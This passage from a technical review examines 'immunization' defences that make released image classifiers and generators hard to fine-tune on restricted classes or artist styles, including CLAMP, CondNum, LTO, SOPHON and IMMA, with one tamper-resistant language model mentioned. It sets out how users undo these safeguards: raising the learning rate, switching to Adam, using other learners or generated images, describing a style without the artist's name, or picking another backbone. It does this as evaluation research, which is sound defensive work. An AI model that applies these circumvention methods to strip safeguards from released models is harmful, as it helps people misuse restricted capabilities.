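for any two sets of weights in the region. One step of training then brings any two starting points closer together. If the two points are the user's weights before and after an update, the inequality means that the next update is at most $c$ times as large as this one. If the first update has size $u$, the total distance the user can travel is at most

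$$u + cu + c^2u + \dots = \frac{u}{1-c}$$

With a first update of 0.1 and a shrink factor of 0.9, the weights can move at most 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.0, however long training runs. A factor of 0.99 raises this limit to 10. The table shows the furthest the weights can move after different numbers of updates.

| Shrink factor | 50 updates | 500 updates | 5,000 updates | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
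| 0.99 | 3.9 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 4.9 | 39.4 | 99.3 | 100 |
| 1 (no shrinking) | 5.0 | 50.0 | 500.0 | none |

After 50 updates, the last three rows are still close together, although their limits are 10, 100 and infinity. They are hard to distinguish with a short simulation that records only the user's progress so far. CLAMP therefore also estimates the shrink factor and uses it to calculate how much progress the user could make later.

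The defender cares about the restricted loss rather than the distance. If $g$ is the gradient at the end of the simulation, $B$ is the remaining distance, and $M$ limits how fast the gradient can change, the loss can fall by at most

$$\lVert g\rVert B + \tfrac{1}{2}MB^2$$

Suppose $\lVert g\rVert$ is 0.2 and $M$ is 0.1. A remaining distance of 1 then allows the loss to fall by at most 0.25, while a distance of 10 allows a fall of 7. The second bound is useless as a guarantee because a model that guesses among ten classes has a loss of only 2.3, and the loss can't go below zero. So the shrink factor has to be well below 1 for the bound to be useful.

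### The penalties

The website Paper Notes lists four penalties in its summary of *Immunizing Models Against Harmful Long-Horizon Fine-Tuning via Contractive Optimization Dynamics*. The defender simulates fine-tuning steps, then updates the released weights to reduce both these penalties and the loss on the original task.

- **Total gain.** This penalty adds the fall in restricted loss during the simulation to the bound on any later fall. It applies when the sum exceeds a small allowance.
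- **Contraction.** The defender nudges the user's weights slightly, runs one training step with and without the nudge, and compares the results. If the gap has not shrunk enough, the penalty rises.
- **Curvature.** The defender measures how sharply the restricted loss curves along the direction in which the user is moving, and penalises low curvature.
- **Starting loss.** The restricted loss must stay high at the start. Otherwise the defender could leave the user little to gain by making the released model good at the restricted task.

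The curvature penalty avoids computing the Hessian. If $\hat u$ is the user's direction of movement and $\delta$ a small distance, the defender estimates the curvature from three values of the restricted loss $L$:

$$\hat\kappa = \frac{L(\omega + \delta\hat u) - 2L(\omega) + L(\omega - \delta\hat u)}{\delta^2}$$

A one-dimensional example shows how curvature limits the user. Suppose the restricted loss starts with slope $g$ and has constant curvature $\kappa$, and the user runs plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$. The first update is $\eta g$, and each later one is $1-\eta\kappa$ times the one before. With $g = 1$, $\kappa = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, this gives the first update of 0.1 and the factor of 0.9 used above. Lowering the curvature to 0.1 gives the factor of 0.99. In total, the parameter moves a distance of $g/\kappa$ and the loss falls by $g^2/(2\kappa)$, which is 0.5 in the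 first case and 5 in the second.

In this formula, CLAMP's curvature penalty reduces the total gain by making $\kappa$ large. The plateaus that Nguyen and colleagues create also reduce it, by making the slope $g$ small.

Contraction alone does not protect a model. On the steep backbone from the earlier example, the user's updates are 1.5, 0.75, 0.375 and so on. The shrink factor is 0.5, but the updates add up to 3, which is the distance to a loss of zero, so the user still gets an excellent classifier. Gradient descent with a suitable step size contracts near any bowl-shaped minimum, good or bad. CLAMP works only if the user's training converges to a bad minimum, which is why it needs the penalty on total gain.

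### CLAMP's classification results

Sarker and colleagues compared CLAMP with CondNum on Stanford Cars and Country211, the two restricted tasks that CondNum's developers had used. Each result is a similarity gap ratio, the percentage of the user's accuracy that the alteration removed.

| Restricted task | CondNum | CLAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars, average | 3.35 | 26.37 |
| Country211, average | 9.49 | 15.56 |
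| Stanford Cars, after 10 passes | 7.91 | 29.38 |
| Stanford Cars, after 50 passes | 1.58 | 24.46 |

After 50 passes, CondNum's effect on car models had almost vanished, while CLAMP kept about five sixths of its effect. Stanford Cars has roughly 8,100 training photographs, so 50 passes with batches of 128 would be about 3,200 updates. The difference is good evidence that CLAMP lasts longer. Still, a ratio of 24 means the user reaches about three quarters of the accuracy the original backbone would have given. On Country211, the user reaches about 84% of the original backbone's accuracy.

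For permitted tasks, the ratios were −2.01 in the car experiment and −0.36 in the country experiment, so the altered backbone was a slightly better starting point than the original.

In Li and colleagues' version of this setup, the user trains a linear probe on a frozen ResNet18, which makes the lasting effect harder to interpret. The probe's cross-entropy loss is convex, so training can't get stuck in a bad local minimum. Either CLAMP has made the features worse for telling cars apart, or the user has not finished training and the ratio would keep falling after 50 passes. As with CondNum, fitting the best probe directly would show which explanation is right.

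### What the bound assumes about the user

The bound is meant to hold for unlimited training, but only for the user in the defender's simulation.

**Step size.** In the one-dimensional example, a smaller step size doesn't change the limit, because $g/\kappa$ does not depend on $\eta$, but a larger one can prevent the weights from reaching it. With $\kappa = 1$ and $\eta = 2.5$, each update is 1.5 times as large as the last and points the opposite way, so the weights swing out of the bowl. Nguyen and colleagues prove that gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss keeps lowering the loss when the step size is below 2 divided by the largest curvature. A defender who raises the curvature therefore lowers the step size at which the user's weights leave the bowl. If the loss keeps rising on all sides, overshooting only hurts the user. In a deep network, however, a user who overshoots may land in a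 better region nearby. Li and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in the learning rate lowered CLAMP's ratio on Stanford Cars from 38.05 to 23.19.

The optimizer matters for the same reason. Adam's updates do not necessarily shrink as the gradient shrinks, so a shrink factor measured with plain gradient descent is a poor guide to what happens with Adam.

**Data.** The defender estimates the slope, curvature and shrink factor on their own images. Other images of the same classes produce a different loss. If the curvature along some direction is 1 on the defender's images but 0.1 on the user's, the user's limit in the example is 10 instead of 1.

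**Starting weights.** The estimates describe weights near the simulated training run. A user may start outside that region by first training on something else or rescaling some of the weights. Even an ordinary user starts with different weights, because a classifier for new classes usually begins with a new random head.

The estimate of the shrink factor may also be too low. The definition requires a single $c$ that holds in every direction, but the defender tests only a few. Suppose updates shrink by a factor of 0.9 in one direction and 0.99 in another. A defender who tested only the first would calculate that a user can move at most 1, but a user moving in the second direction could move 10. CLAMP therefore minimises an estimate of the bound, and the result is not a proof about the released model.

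### From whole datasets to restricted classes

Like EncoderLock, both methods restrict an entire dataset rather than some of its classes. CIFAR-10 and ImageNette both include dogs and trucks (English springer spaniels and garbage trucks in ImageNette), yet the SOPHON model classified ImageNette with 96.2% accuracy and resisted learning CIFAR-10. The model may therefore have learned to respond to the look of CIFAR-10's tiny photographs as much as to their subjects. A model cannot use that shortcut when the restricted and permitted classes come from the same dataset.

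Deng and colleagues tested SOPHON only on the original task, so their results also give little evidence about learning new permitted classes. A defender could borrow LTO's solution and replace the reinforcement step with a simulated user who learns permitted classes. CLAMP is closer to what a publisher of a shared backbone needs because it was designed to preserve fine-tuning on benign tasks. Its classification version is also meant to reduce conflicts between the gradients of the two objectives. Those conflicts should be much worse when the restricted and permitted classes are both dog breeds.

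Mixed tasks pose a further problem for CLAMP. A user who builds one classifier for beagles, golden retrievers and three other breeds trains on all five together. The bound limits how far the weights move when they follow the restricted loss, but the defender deliberately leaves them free to move in response to the permitted images. Learning the permitted breeds could therefore move the shared weights out of the region where beagles are hard to learn.

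Five-shot users also have far less data than the users in these experiments. SOPHON's user had tens of thousands of restricted images, whereas a 5-way 5-shot task has 25. The fine-tuning recipe from Dhillon and colleagues makes 25 passes through the support set, which is only 25 updates if all the images fit in one batch, fewer than SOPHON simulates. A model trained for thousands of steps on 25 images would mostly memorise them. Against such users, a defender would do better to simulate many small support sets, as LTO does, than a few long runs on large ones, because variation between support sets matters more than the length of the simulation.

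A user who classifies with prototypes takes no training steps, so there is nothing to contract. Both methods hinder that user only to the extent that they have damaged the features. SOPHON's 10.4% with a frozen backbone and a new head does not establish severe damage, because the same head on the original backbone reached only 44.5% and was still improving after 20 passes. The training was too slow to show what either set of features contained.

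## Testing the altered backbone against other ways of adapting it

SOPHON's long runs with Adam showed that the result for an altered backbone depends on how the tester trains the classifier. A real user can train it differently, so a publisher needs to know how quickly protection fades as the user's training departs from what the defender simulated.

### An order for the tests

A useful evaluation starts from the defender's own assumptions and moves away from them gradually:

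1. **Repeat the assumed adaptation.** Run the simulated learner with the simulated settings, on images that the defender has not used. If the defence fails here, there is no need to go on.
2. **Change one thing at a time.** Vary the number of labelled images, the length of training, the learning rate, the optimizer, the learner and the source of the images. Put everything else back each time, so that any fall in protection has a known cause.
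3. **Tune the user's training.** Search for the settings that work best on the altered backbone, with as much effort as the defender spent on the defence.
4. **Combine the changes.** A real user can collect more images and raise the learning rate as well.

Every change to the adaptation method should also be tested on the unaltered backbone, with a separate hyperparameter search. Otherwise, an optimizer that improves results on every backbone would look like a weakness in the defence.

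These tests are practical because few-shot training is quick. Suppose a tester tries four training set sizes, four training lengths, five learning rates, three optimizers and three learners. Changing one setting at a time takes 15 runs, while trying every combination takes 720. On CIFAR100, Zheng and colleagues report training times of 40 to 70 seconds for their three CLIP learners. If training time grows in proportion to the number of images and the number of passes over them, all 720 runs would take just under three days on one graphics card.

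It is easy to neglect tuning the adaptation methods being tested. In their CLIP experiments, Zheng and colleagues set the defender's learning rate for the image encoder to $10^{-6}$ on CIFAR100 and $10^{-5}$ on ImageNet. They give a single rate of $10^{-6}$ for basic fine-tuning, and they kept the published settings for CoOp and Tip-Adapter. On ImageNet, the user's learning rate for fine-tuning was therefore a tenth of the defender's, so fine-tuning may not have moved the weights far enough to undo the alteration.

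It is less obvious how to choose training settings for a user who has only five images per class. One option is to train on four, check on the fifth, and rotate, which uses only what the user has. Another is to choose the settings that score best on the test images. This overstates what a lone user could do, but someone with plenty of images might find good settings and share them. The backbone's publisher should probably measure performance both ways.

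### More images and longer training

Zheng and colleagues ran three such tests on LTO, all with CLIP on the ImageNet mammal group. In the first two, the defender still had five images per class and simulated the usual training, but the user had up to four times as many images or trained for up to four times as many passes. The table gives the DropRatio, which is the accuracy lost on restricted classes divided by the accuracy lost on permitted ones.

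| Few-shot learner | Assumed training | 10 images | 15 images | 20 images | 2× passes | 3× passes | 4× passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic fine-tuning | 9.93 | 6.34 | 2.76 | 2.82 | 3.06 | 4.66 | 3.64 |
| CoOp | 6.15 | 2.46 | 2.26 | 2.32 | 4.66 | 2.52 | 1.99 |
| Tip-Adapter | 5.92 | 3.09 | 3.06 | 3.76 | 2.68 | 3.41 | 3.16 |

They conclude that a user needs much more data than the simulated learner had, and even then recovers only part of the lost accuracy. The ratios fall a lot as the number of images increases, though they all stay above 1, so mammals remain harder to learn than permitted classes. With basic fine-tuning, a 2-point loss on permitted classes would correspond to a loss on mammals of about 20 points with five images and under 6 points with twenty.

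The falls in the ratio look even larger when measured relative to 1, the value that indicates equal damage. Using four times as many images removed 80% of the excess over 1 for basic fine-tuning, 74% for CoOp and 44% for Tip-Adapter. Using four times as many passes removed 70%, 81% and 56%, respectively.

The user also did not always need many more images or training passes. With CoOp, ten images per class did nearly as much damage as twenty. With basic fine-tuning, doubling the number of passes cut the ratio by more than two thirds.

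The ratios seem to level off after that, which might mean some of the protection lasts. But the table has no margins of error, and the ratio for basic fine-tuning goes from 3.06 to 4.66 and back to 3.64 as training gets longer. With that much variation, a slow decline would be hard to see. These tests also don't show what happens at 50 times the number of simulated passes, which is roughly where SOPHON's tests became interesting.

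DropRatio's fixed loss on permitted classes complicates the comparison, because extra images should help the user recover those classes too. If Zheng and colleagues chose the version separately for each test, the user with twenty images faced a more heavily altered backbone than the user with five. A publisher must choose one version before release, so the relevant test would keep that version fixed and report accuracy on both permitted and restricted classes.

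Mammals were also a favourable group because their starting ratio was above the nine-group average for all three learners. Clothing had the lowest ratios, so it had much less protection to lose.

### A learner the defender did not expect

In the third test, the defender simulated one learner and the user ran another.

| Learner the defender simulated | User runs basic fine-tuning | User runs CoOp | User runs Tip-Adapter |
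|---|---|---|---|
| Basic fine-tuning | 9.93 | 4.71 | 7.33 |
| CoOp | 4.79 | 6.15 | 4.34 |
| Tip-Adapter | 4.16 | 7.75 | 5.92 |

Zheng and colleagues take this to show that the choice of simulated learner makes little difference, but only some of the results fit that interpretation. CoOp did worst on the backbone prepared for Tip-Adapter, and Tip-Adapter did worst on the one prepared for basic fine-tuning. But for a user who runs basic fine-tuning, the ratio falls by more than half when the defender prepared for either of the other learners. Across the table, the ratio averages 7.33 when the learners match and 5.51 when they don't.

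The publisher releases one backbone and the user then picks the learner, so the lowest number in each row matters most. These are 4.71, 4.34 and 4.16, equivalent to losses of roughly 8 to 9 points on mammals when permitted classes lose 2. By this measure, an unexpected learner does less harm to LTO than extra images or passes do. (The user, of course, wants high accuracy rather than a low ratio, and the learner with the lowest ratio may not be the most accurate.)

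The three learners are fairly similar, however, because they all use CLIP's text features for the class names and here train the same parts of CLIP. A linear probe that ignores the class names would differ more from them. The gap between CoOp and SEPRES on the unlearned CLIP shows how much the learner can matter.

### Changing the optimizer and learning rate

In November 2026, Li and colleagues published a broader test of four related methods. Two of them, CondNum and CLAMP, protect image classifiers. For both, the user trains a linear probe on a frozen ResNet-18 for 50 passes, and the score is the similarity gap ratio (SGR). The test did not include LTO, so the results don't show how LTO would respond to a new optimizer or learning rate.

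With the assumed training, the SGR on Stanford Cars was 38.05 for CLAMP and 20.99 for CondNum. CLAMP's developers had measured 26.37 and 3.35 on the same dataset. Both defences were therefore stronger at the start of the new study, so its later results cannot be blamed on a failure to reproduce them. The gap between CondNum's two scores also shows how much an SGR can depend on the details of an ordinary user's training.

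CondNum is meant to slow plain gradient descent, so Li and colleagues instead used Adam to train the probe on both the original and the altered backbone. The accuracies below are averages over the 50 passes, with the original backbone first and the altered one second.

| Restricted task | SGR, gradient descent | SGR, Adam | Accuracy, gradient descent | Accuracy, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 20.99 | 14.54 | 28.3% / 22.7% | 35.6% / 30.4% |
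| Food-101 (dishes) | 4.65 | 2.92 | 47.7% / 45.5% | 49.6% / 48.1% |
| Flowers-102 | 5.61 | 0.93 | 75.2% / 71.2% | 78.6% / 77.8% |
| VMMRdb-196 (car models) | 35.58 | 10.09 | 11.7% / 7.8% | 17.3% / 15.6% |

On Flowers-102 the protection almost disappeared. On VMMRdb-196, Adam doubled the user's accuracy with the altered backbone to 15.6%. Adam also improved accuracy with the original backbone, and some protection remains when both use the same optimizer. Comparing the altered backbone with Adam to the original without it, which reached 11.7%, would give an SGR of about −33, as if CondNum had helped the user.

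On Stanford Cars, CondNum held up better under Adam than the drop in SGR suggests. The accuracy gap between the two backbones was 5.6 points with gradient descent and 5.2 with Adam, so the SGR fell mainly because both accuracies rose. The gap may have persisted because Adam cannot fully correct a stretched direction that mixes several features, or because CondNum's retraining destroyed some information about cars.

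For CLAMP, Li and colleagues kept the optimizer and raised the learning rate.

| Restricted task | SGR at the assumed rate (0.01) | SGR at 0.03 | SGR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 38.05 | 28.50 | 23.19 |
| Flowers-102 | 20.58 | 12.85 | 6.87 |

The SGR was still falling at the highest rate in the test, so an even higher one might have lowered it further. There is also a sign that the assumed user was badly tuned to begin with. At the assumed rate, a probe on the *unaltered* ResNet-18 reached only 42.7% on Flowers-102, while the probe in the CondNum tests reached 75.2%. On Stanford Cars the figures were 15.9% and 28.3%. The two setups differ in other ways as well, but a user who gets little more than half the available accuracy from an ordinary backbone is a weak opponent for a defence. (For CondNum, whose theory assumes the best step size, the probe already used the best learning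 rate for each dataset.)

Rosati and colleagues found the same sensitivity in language models. At their lowest learning rate, one tamper-resistant model had only 31% accuracy on a restricted subject after 510 training steps. At five times that rate, it reached 61% in about 126 steps.

Chris Thomas is an author on both the November study and the CLAMP paper, so CLAMP's losses are unlikely to come from unfamiliarity with the method.

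### Images from another source

A publisher may have no photographs of a restricted class, or no legal way to collect them. Li and colleagues therefore tested CondNum with a defender who knew only the class names and generated pictures with the image model FLUX.2. The user still trained on real photographs.

| Restricted task | SGR, defender has real photographs | SGR, defender has generated pictures | Final accuracy, original backbone | Final accuracy, altered with generated pictures |
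|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 20.99 | 6.71 | 32.95% | 33.04% |
| Flowers-102 | 5.61 | −4.98 | 78.11% | 79.91% |
| VMMRdb-196 | 35.58 | 6.45 | 14.70% | 15.31% |

By the end of training, the backbone altered with generated pictures performed at least as well as the original on all three tasks. A defender who tested it on more generated pictures might not have noticed this.

This change of source is extreme. Two independent collections of photographs would resemble each other more, but the classifier tests did not compare any, so the loss from that milder mismatch is unknown. Generated pictures can also work for other methods, as Ding and colleagues found with the description-only version of EncoderLock.

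Li and colleagues also found that slightly changing the user's own training images raised accuracy with the altered backbone on every classification dataset, for both defences.

### Evidence from related methods

All the classifier tests kept the backbone frozen. *Non-transferable learning*, an older family of methods that includes NTL and CUTI, tries to make a model useless on a restricted kind of image. *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (2025) reports a benchmark of five such methods on nine datasets that included fine-tuning. None of the five fully resisted a user with labelled images of the restricted kind, and training all the weights usually worked better for the user than training some of them. Even without labels, a user could recover part of the lost accuracy. Further training on a tenth of the permitted data did not directly restore that accuracy, so these methods may hold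 up better against people who have no interest in the restricted images.

Li and colleagues also tested two defences, IMMA and CLAMP, on image generators, where the user fine-tunes a small add-on to the model to imitate an artist's style. Across five artists, a learning rate ten times the assumed one cut the average SGR from 20.0 to 3.5 for IMMA and from 29.5 to 9.2 for CLAMP. The original model's similarity to the artist's work fell by an average of 0.009 at the higher rate, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while similarity rose by 0.100 for the model immunized with IMMA and 0.127 for the one immunized with CLAMP. The higher rate therefore mostly undid the defences and did little to make imitation easier in general.

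A third defence, MIMA, protects several styles at once. Its average SGR fell from 20.8 to −5.3 under the same change, so the immunized model had become the better starting point for imitation.

### Defenders who anticipate the change

The obvious response is to simulate the change in advance. Li and colleagues tried this only for image generators, in two ways.

In the first, they trained both defences against three times the usual learning rate, and the user then fine-tuned at that rate. The table shows the SGR averaged over the five artists.

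| Defence | Usual rate for both sides | Higher rate for the user only | Higher rate for both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMMA | 20.0 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| CLAMP | 29.5 | 20.6 | 14.7 |

Anticipating the learning rate did not help, and CLAMP did noticeably worse. Li and colleagues attribute the weakness of these defences to overfitting to one particular way of training. That can't fully explain the learning rate result, because preparing for the right rate should then have restored the protection. A user who takes larger steps may be harder to stop, or the defence may have needed new settings to suit the new rate.

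The second attempt varied the training captions. IMMA normally trains with a caption that names the artist, and a user can get around it by describing the style without the name. Training with five differently worded captions did not help, as the average SGR against a nameless description was 8.8, compared with 9.1 for a single caption.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because all five captions contained the artist's name. The defender had prepared for different wording but not for a missing name. That matters because an analysis of the weights showed that IMMA had amplified the protected name 58 to 111 times, and other artists' names only 11 to 15 times. A fairer test would include descriptions without the name in the defence and have the user write new ones.

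Neither attempt provides much evidence about classifiers. A defender could simulate many learners, learning rates and image sources together, as SOPHON does with learning rates and batch sizes. The mismatched-learner results give some reason to think this would help LTO, since a backbone prepared for one learner kept part of its effect on the others. But it would take more computation, and the user could still look for a combination outside the simulated range.

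### Choosing another backbone

A user does not have to defeat the alteration at all, because other public backbones are available. Counting those and training from scratch, the accuracy that a defender really takes away is

$$A_{\text{original}} - \max\left(A_{\text{altered}},\, A_{\text{substitute}},\, A_{\text{scratch}}\right)$$

where each $A$ is the best accuracy the user can reach from that starting point. Improving the defence lowers only $A_{\text{altered}}$, which stops mattering once one of the others is higher.

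Ding and colleagues trained five similar backbones on different sets of digits, which makes it possible to compare substitutes, although they did not set out to test them. The table shows how well a new head on each unaltered backbone classified two other sets.

| Backbone trained on | Scanned mail digits (USPS) | Street-view house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.4% | 43.7% |
| MNIST-M | 94.7% | 53.8% |
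| Synthetic digits | 93.6% | 90.4% |
| USPS | (original task) | 58.2% |
| Street-view house numbers | 92.7% | (original task) |

EncoderLock lowered the MNIST-M backbone's accuracy on USPS to 17.8%, but a user who switched to the MNIST backbone would get 96.4%, slightly more than before the restriction.

A restriction is most useful on a backbone that is unusually good at the restricted task. The synthetic-digit backbone was by far the best at reading house numbers, and EncoderLock cut its accuracy from 90.4% to 41.4%. A user who switches to the best substitute in the table gets 58.2%, which is still 32 points below the original backbone.

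For ordinary photographs, good substitutes for an altered backbone are probably common, as the comparison by Galan-Cuenca and colleagues suggested. The backbones in the LTO experiments have an even closer substitute, because anyone can download the original ResNet18 and CLIP. The alteration can affect people who know about it only if it is made before the first release, and later backbones from other publishers may still surpass the altered one.

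Several publishers could agree to restrict the same classes, which would remove the best substitutes first, but a determined user would need only one good backbone from outside the agreement. Rosati and colleagues' analysis excludes attackers who can train a model from scratch or distil one, because they assume such attackers need a large budget, but switching to another backbone doesn't require one.

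### What a partial obstacle is worth

Many people use whatever backbone their software downloads by default. Rosati and colleagues distinguish between preventing accidental misuse, where nobody is trying to defeat the defence, and stopping motivated attackers. Someone who trains a general photo classifier on a large collection may include restricted classes without caring much about them, and the result under ordinary settings is a reasonable guide to how well the defence works in that case. Its strength against someone who specifically wants a restricted class should be judged by the best result a tester can get by any method, including using a different backbone.

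A motivated user may need little extra training time. Zheng and colleagues report that basic fine-tuning on ImageNet takes about 20 minutes, so four times as many passes would take about 80 minutes. The extra passes, about an hour on one graphics card, cut the mammal group's DropRatio from 9.93 to 3.64. The defender's training took nearly four and a half hours.

Extra images can be harder for a user to get than extra training time. Going from five photographs per class to twenty is trivial for lions but may be difficult for a rare weapon or a private individual. A defence that fails only when the user has more images could therefore be useful in cases where one that fails with longer training would not. LTO weakened in both tests, but Zheng and colleagues did not test whether five images are enough to learn a restricted class when the user also tunes the learning rate, the optimizer and the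 number of passes.

The publisher has to weigh any such benefit against the loss to everyone else. At the usual DropRatio setting, people who build classifiers for permitted classes lose about 2 points of accuracy on average, whether or not anyone ever tries to learn a restricted class. They too can switch to another backbone.
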